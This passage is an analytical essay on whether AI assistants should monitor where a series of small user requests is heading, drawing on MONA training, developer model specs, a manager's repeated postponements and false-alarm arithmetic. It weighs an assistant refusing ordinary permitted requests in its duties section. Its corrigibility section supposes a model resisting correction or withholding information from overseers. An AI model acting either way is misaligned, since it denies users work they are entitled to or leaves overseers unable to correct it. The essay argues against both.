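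In MONA, the overseer supplies the foresight. The overseer judges each step separately, like a user who approves one draft at a time, but also considers where the step is likely to lead. If the overseer only compared each draft of the report with the previous one, an agent could earn full approval for all fifty cuts. An overseer who knew the report's purpose might stop approving cuts at the twentieth.

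That overseer needs to learn what users later regret. Developers could use past complaints to improve the overseer's predictions, as long as the reward for a particular step never depended on how that step turned out. Lowering an assistant's reward when a user complains months later would make approval depend on results again, and could reward the assistant for discouraging complaints.

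## Whether an assistant should watch where a series is heading

An assistant can count words, keep old drafts and store a user's limits, but it shouldn't necessarily do so. Many people want an assistant to do what they ask and leave the planning to them.

### The argument from authorization

1. The user authorized each step.
2. Anyone who authorizes every part of something authorizes the whole.
3. So the user authorized the whole series, including the place where it ended.

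If this is right, an assistant only needs to judge each request on its own, and bringing up their combined effect reopens a decision the user has already made.

The second premise holds in some cases. A diner who orders each dish from a menu with prices can hardly object to the total. But a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. A wall built from light bricks can be heavy, for example.

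Suppose a manager asks an assistant every Monday to move her meeting with a new employee to the following week, because something urgent has come up. After twelve Mondays, the employee has worked there for nearly three months without meeting her. If she lost count, she agreed to each one-week delay without agreeing to a three-month delay. The diner could see the prices and add them up, but the manager didn't know how long the total delay had become. If she had known, her agreement would have covered all of it.

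A defender can repair the premise by requiring that the user know the running total at every step, but the repaired version still fails when preferences form a loop. The self-torturer always knows his setting and agrees to each of a thousand increases, yet he would refuse if asked to go straight from 0 to 1,000. Nothing in the argument justifies favoring the thousand small answers over that refusal. One explanation is that he really made the small decisions, while the question about the whole is hypothetical. Although this is a good reason to hold him responsible for the result, it is a weak reason for a helper who has heard both answers to ignore the refusal.

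The premise also fails when the burden falls on other people. The employee never agreed to anything. He would have no complaint about one postponed meeting, because people accept small impositions from each other on the understanding that they stay small. The manager can't agree to three months of postponements on his behalf, just as none of the 1,000 users who booked restaurant tables could consent for the other 999.

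Part of the argument is correct. The manager can't accuse the assistant of acting without permission, and she bears most of the responsibility for what happened. But if a client had authorized every withdrawal, we would still expect the accountant to mention that the account will be empty by June. Permission to do something doesn't determine what you ought to say about it. So even if the second premise were true, the argument would count only against an assistant obstructing its user, not against it speaking up.

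### Four possible duties

An assistant that does more than judge each request separately could take on any of four duties, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Duty | What the assistant does at the fifth postponement | Cost if the manager meant to postpone all along |
|---|---|---|
| Remember stated limits | Reminds her that she wanted to meet every new employee within a month | A sentence to read |
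| Report where things are heading | Moves the meeting and mentions that this is the fifth week running | A sentence to read |
| Ask for renewed approval | Waits until she says whether to keep postponing | An interruption, and a delay if she is away |
| Decline to continue | Leaves the meeting where it is | She has to move it herself |

The case for remembering stated limits is strong, because the assistant doesn't have to guess what is good for anyone; the manager, for example, chose the one-month limit. But people set limits casually and circumstances change, so an assistant that treats every old remark as binding will be a nuisance. The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sensibly advised that when it is hard to tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, allowing for how much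 time has passed. That justifies a reminder but not a refusal. Remembering limits also doesn't help people who never set one, such as the user who kept shortening her report.

Telling users where a series is heading gives them the information that the authorization argument assumes they have, and leaves the decision with them. The risk depends on what the assistant reports. "You have moved this meeting five times" is a fact the assistant can easily check. "At this rate you won't meet him before his probation ends" assumes that the pattern will continue. "You are neglecting him" is a judgment, and the assistant may not know that the user has lunch with him every day. An assistant can avoid most of the risk by sticking to facts and labeling any projections.

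Reports have two weaknesses, however. People stop reading messages that appear too often, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. A report also can't help someone who already knows what is in it. The manager may know that this is the twelfth postponement and still think, correctly, that the client matters more than the meeting this week.

Asking for renewed approval goes further, because the assistant stops until it gets an answer. If the user approves the whole, she has authorized the outcome directly, so the second premise is no longer necessary. This duty is appropriate when the next step will be hard to reverse or when the user seems to have stopped reading.

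But an agent that stops to ask at six in the evening may lose a night's work. The question also has to be about where the series is heading. If the assistant asks whether to move this week's meeting, the manager will say yes for the thirteenth time. It should ask whether she is content to reach the end of the quarter without having met him. A manager whose preferences form a loop may say no to that and yes to the next postponement. The assistant can then point out the conflict and ask which answer she wants to act on.

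Declining to continue is the only duty that helps a person who knows what is happening, dislikes it and carries on anyway. The case for it is strongest when the person asked for it in advance. If the manager had told the assistant not to let her postpone more than twice, whatever she said later, refusing the third request would be following her instructions. Without such an instruction, the assistant would be substituting its judgment for hers. Refusing would also achieve little, since she can move the meeting herself in ten seconds.

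One way to limit this duty is to ask whether the assistant would do the whole thing in response to a single request. If the manager asked it to cancel all her meetings with the employee until spring, it would presumably do so, perhaps with a comment, so it has no good reason to refuse the twelfth postponement. Nor does it have a good reason to refuse the 3,642-word version of the report, which any assistant would produce on request. A helper who controlled the self-torturer's device could refuse the last settings, because nobody should agree to a single request to go straight to them. Reaching an outcome gradually makes it less likely that anybody chose it, but doesn't make the outcome itself worse, so it is enough for the assistant to ask about it.

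### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should treat a user's longer-term interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave and what it wants Claude to value. According to the document, Claude should attend to what a person wants from the present exchange, the goals behind the request, and standards the person hasn't mentioned. It should also respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives and care about their long-term flourishing.

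Those last two aims can conflict. Askell and colleagues observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and they don't want Claude to do this. But they also consider paternalism and moralizing disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

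By their standard, reliance on an assistant is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve. Similarly, a bookkeeper can hand over the monthly accounts and let her skills fade, unless she has said she wants to keep in practice.

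The standard fits a series of requests well because it covers the pattern as well as the latest request. It is hard to apply, though, because the reflection hasn't happened yet, so Claude has to predict the result or ask. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Together these instructions favour remembering, reporting and asking over refusing, at least in matters that are the user's own business.

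OpenAI replaced its *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. The company's models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the problem of the fifty cuts. In it, OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, and equally rejects one that privately decides what someone "really" wants.

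OpenAI's middle course is to let the model raise things the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not act on its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as though the user had already chosen it. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

OpenAI also says that its models should not autonomously pursue even the goal of benefiting humanity. They instead follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model may therefore consider where a series of requests is leading, but it may not adopt a better outcome as its own goal.

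Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is easy in one respect, because there is a single message to regret and the model can speak up before sending it. When a report is shortened through dozens of small cuts, there is no single cut that anyone would regret.

The new version also lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz dislikes the change, but it suits people who find such messages irritating and know what they are giving up. It carries some risk on a long job, because a user who says "stop telling me about these" in the first week may forget by the tenth that there are side effects to report.

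Neither document records what models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### Paternalism and changes of mind

The most common objection to any of this is that it's paternalistic. Adults are entitled to make a series of bad choices, and few people want software that comments on them. This is a serious objection to refusing, less so to asking repeated questions, and much less so to plainly stating a fact. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good, and telling the manager that she has postponed five times doesn't interfere with her choice. Keeping quiet can be disrespectful too, if she would obviously want to know.

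Tone and frequency still matter, because even a correct count will soon feel like a reproach if it appears every Monday. The assistant could ask early on whether she wants such reminders and then do as she says, so that the tracking is also something she chose.

A related objection is that people change their minds. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the person's news feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks why last month's behaviour should carry more authority than what a person deliberately asks for today. The same objection applies to an assistant that holds a user to the length she first had in mind.

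But his distinction between behaviour and deliberate requests also counts against relying on approvals. He points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and their viewing time doesn't reveal which. Fifty approvals are similarly ambiguous. An assistant that infers from them that the user must want a very short report is reading a preference into her behaviour, much as the news feed did. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by asking her.

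A harder case arises when the series itself changed the user's taste. After thirty cuts, she may have come to like terse writing and find her original draft bloated. It is unclear whether her earlier or her present taste should count. Her present taste probably should, since she will use the report, but only if she still prefers the short version when she sees it beside the original. If she does, the assistant has no further reason to worry about what she thought at the start.

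### What the assistant has to remember

An assistant can't report a trend without keeping a record, and records can leak. Some trends require a much larger record than others. To track the shrinking report, the assistant needs the original word count, the current one and any limit the user has set. To track the postponed meetings, it needs a count of the postponements. But to notice that someone now asks for advice before answering any friend's message, it would have to remember months of private conversations, many of them about people who never agreed to be in its records.

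So tracking intrudes most on privacy in personal matters, which are also where conversations with Claude most often had the potential to distort people's judgment. An assistant could partly address this by tracking each document or project separately by default, asking before connecting anything across them, and letting the user see and delete what it keeps. It would then notice the fifty cuts to a document, but not that someone has stopped answering friends without its help.

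The reminder can also reveal private information. A colleague who sees "this is the fifth time you have moved your meeting with him" on the manager's screen learns more than they would from the new date alone. OpenAI's new guidance partly addresses this, since according to Mowshowitz it calls for models to use a person's history to adjust their answers without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of the current request or revealing private information.

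### Questions that steer the answer

An assistant can influence what people choose by deciding when and how to ask. In *Confirmation prompts can change subscription choices, but add checkout friction*, Nordqvist (2026) reports on research by Kellen Mrkva, Shannon Duncan, Marissa Sharif and Stanley Zuo on prompts that ask customers to confirm a choice or switch to an alternative. In one field experiment, asking people to reconsider a subscription raised the share who chose an annual plan by more than eight percentage points. In a separate retail test, a similar prompt reduced purchases of what customers had originally picked.

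A question at a checkpoint has the same form, so it will probably lead some users to change their original choice even though it was fine. The assistant could also get different answers to the same question by describing the fiftieth draft as 2 percent shorter than the previous one or 64 percent shorter than the first, even though both descriptions are true.

An assistant that stays silent still influences the user, who is left with the comparison that makes each step look small. The practical remedy is to remove the assistant's discretion over when and how to ask. If the rule is to ask at losses of 20, 40 and 60 percent, in the same words each time and with both comparisons shown, the assistant can't choose the moment when the user is most likely to agree with it. The user or the company would set the rule before the series began. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked its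 models to avoid steering users with an agenda while still clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback. A fixed schedule makes it easier to check whether a model does both.

Fixed rules will sometimes prompt a question at a pointless moment. They also let the company decide when the questions come, and a company that charges by the request has a commercial reason to set the first one late.

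### Caring about outcomes and accepting correction

Rewarding a model for good long-run results for its users might also make it harder to correct. If the model predicts that those results will be worse once it is corrected or switched off, it has a reason to resist, or to withhold information that would lead people to correct it. A model that only tries to answer the current request well has much less reason to do either.

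An assistant can predict an outcome without having the job of bringing it about. A navigation app shows the arrival time and keeps showing it when the driver takes a longer road. An assistant needs only this kind of prediction to remember, report and ask. Declining to continue is different, because the assistant then acts on its own forecast against the user's wishes. This gives developers who worry about resistance to correction another reason to have the assistant go no further than asking. The MONA training method similarly separates predicting outcomes from pursuing them, by leaving long-range foresight to an overseer.

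The separation is less certain to hold in a very capable model. Training a model to notice when users are heading for trouble might also make it want to prevent the trouble. Anthropic accepts more of this risk than OpenAI does because it wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing. It tries to contain the risk by ranking safety above other values. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, though it may say that it disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new *Model Spec* likewise requires models to support correction and shutdown and to report signs of their own misalignment. These documents can't show whether either company's training reliably produces this behaviour, which has to be tested.

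### How many warnings would be right

Even a well-behaved assistant has to forecast which series are going wrong, and most probably aren't. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 series are heading somewhere the user would refuse. A detector catches 90 percent of these and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the rest. It flags

20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1 = 18 + 98 = 116 series.

Only 18 of the 116 flagged users, about 16 percent, are in trouble. A detector can be 90 percent accurate and still be wrong about roughly five of every six users it flags, because harmless series are so much more common than harmful ones.

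How the assistant should respond to a flag depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. If it asks a question that takes ten seconds to answer, the 116 questions take users about 19 minutes in total, or 64 seconds for each of the 18 real cases. If every user in trouble notices the problem when asked, the questions are worthwhile as long as drifting wastes more than about a minute of a user's time. If only a third of them notice, drifting has to waste a little over three minutes.

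Suppose the assistant refuses instead of asking, and each user it wrongly refuses loses half an hour finding another way to do the job. The 98 false alarms waste 49 hours in total. Even if refusing always worked, each of the 18 real cases would have to save its user more than 2 hours and 43 minutes to make up for that. Asking also lets users who are happy with where they are going say so, and the assistant can then carry on.

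The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Researchers can't tell from records of deployed assistants how many series lead to unwanted outcomes, because they can rarely follow one person from the first request to the final outcome.

| Unwanted series per 1,000 | False alarm rate | Series flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 102 | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 116 | 16% |
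| 20 | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 180 | 50% |

The detector catches 90 percent of the unwanted series in every row. When such series are rare, even ten-second questions may not be worth asking, and a note in the margin that needs no answer would be better. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent helps more than catching every unwanted series would, because catching them all at the same false alarm rate would find only two more real cases.

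Checking the same series repeatedly makes false alarms more common. If the detector checks each series five times and its mistakes are independent, 41 percent of the harmless series, about 401, will get at least one false alarm. People who have answered several pointless questions will read the next one less carefully, so the harm from an unnecessary question goes beyond the ten seconds spent answering it.

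Even refusing can pass the test when the stakes are higher. If drifting would waste 40 hours of a user's work, preventing it in 18 series outweighs the 49 hours lost to false alarms. But asking questions would catch the same 18 series and take only 19 minutes in total. Refusing is better only for users who would answer the question, carry on and regret it, and the detector can't identify those users.
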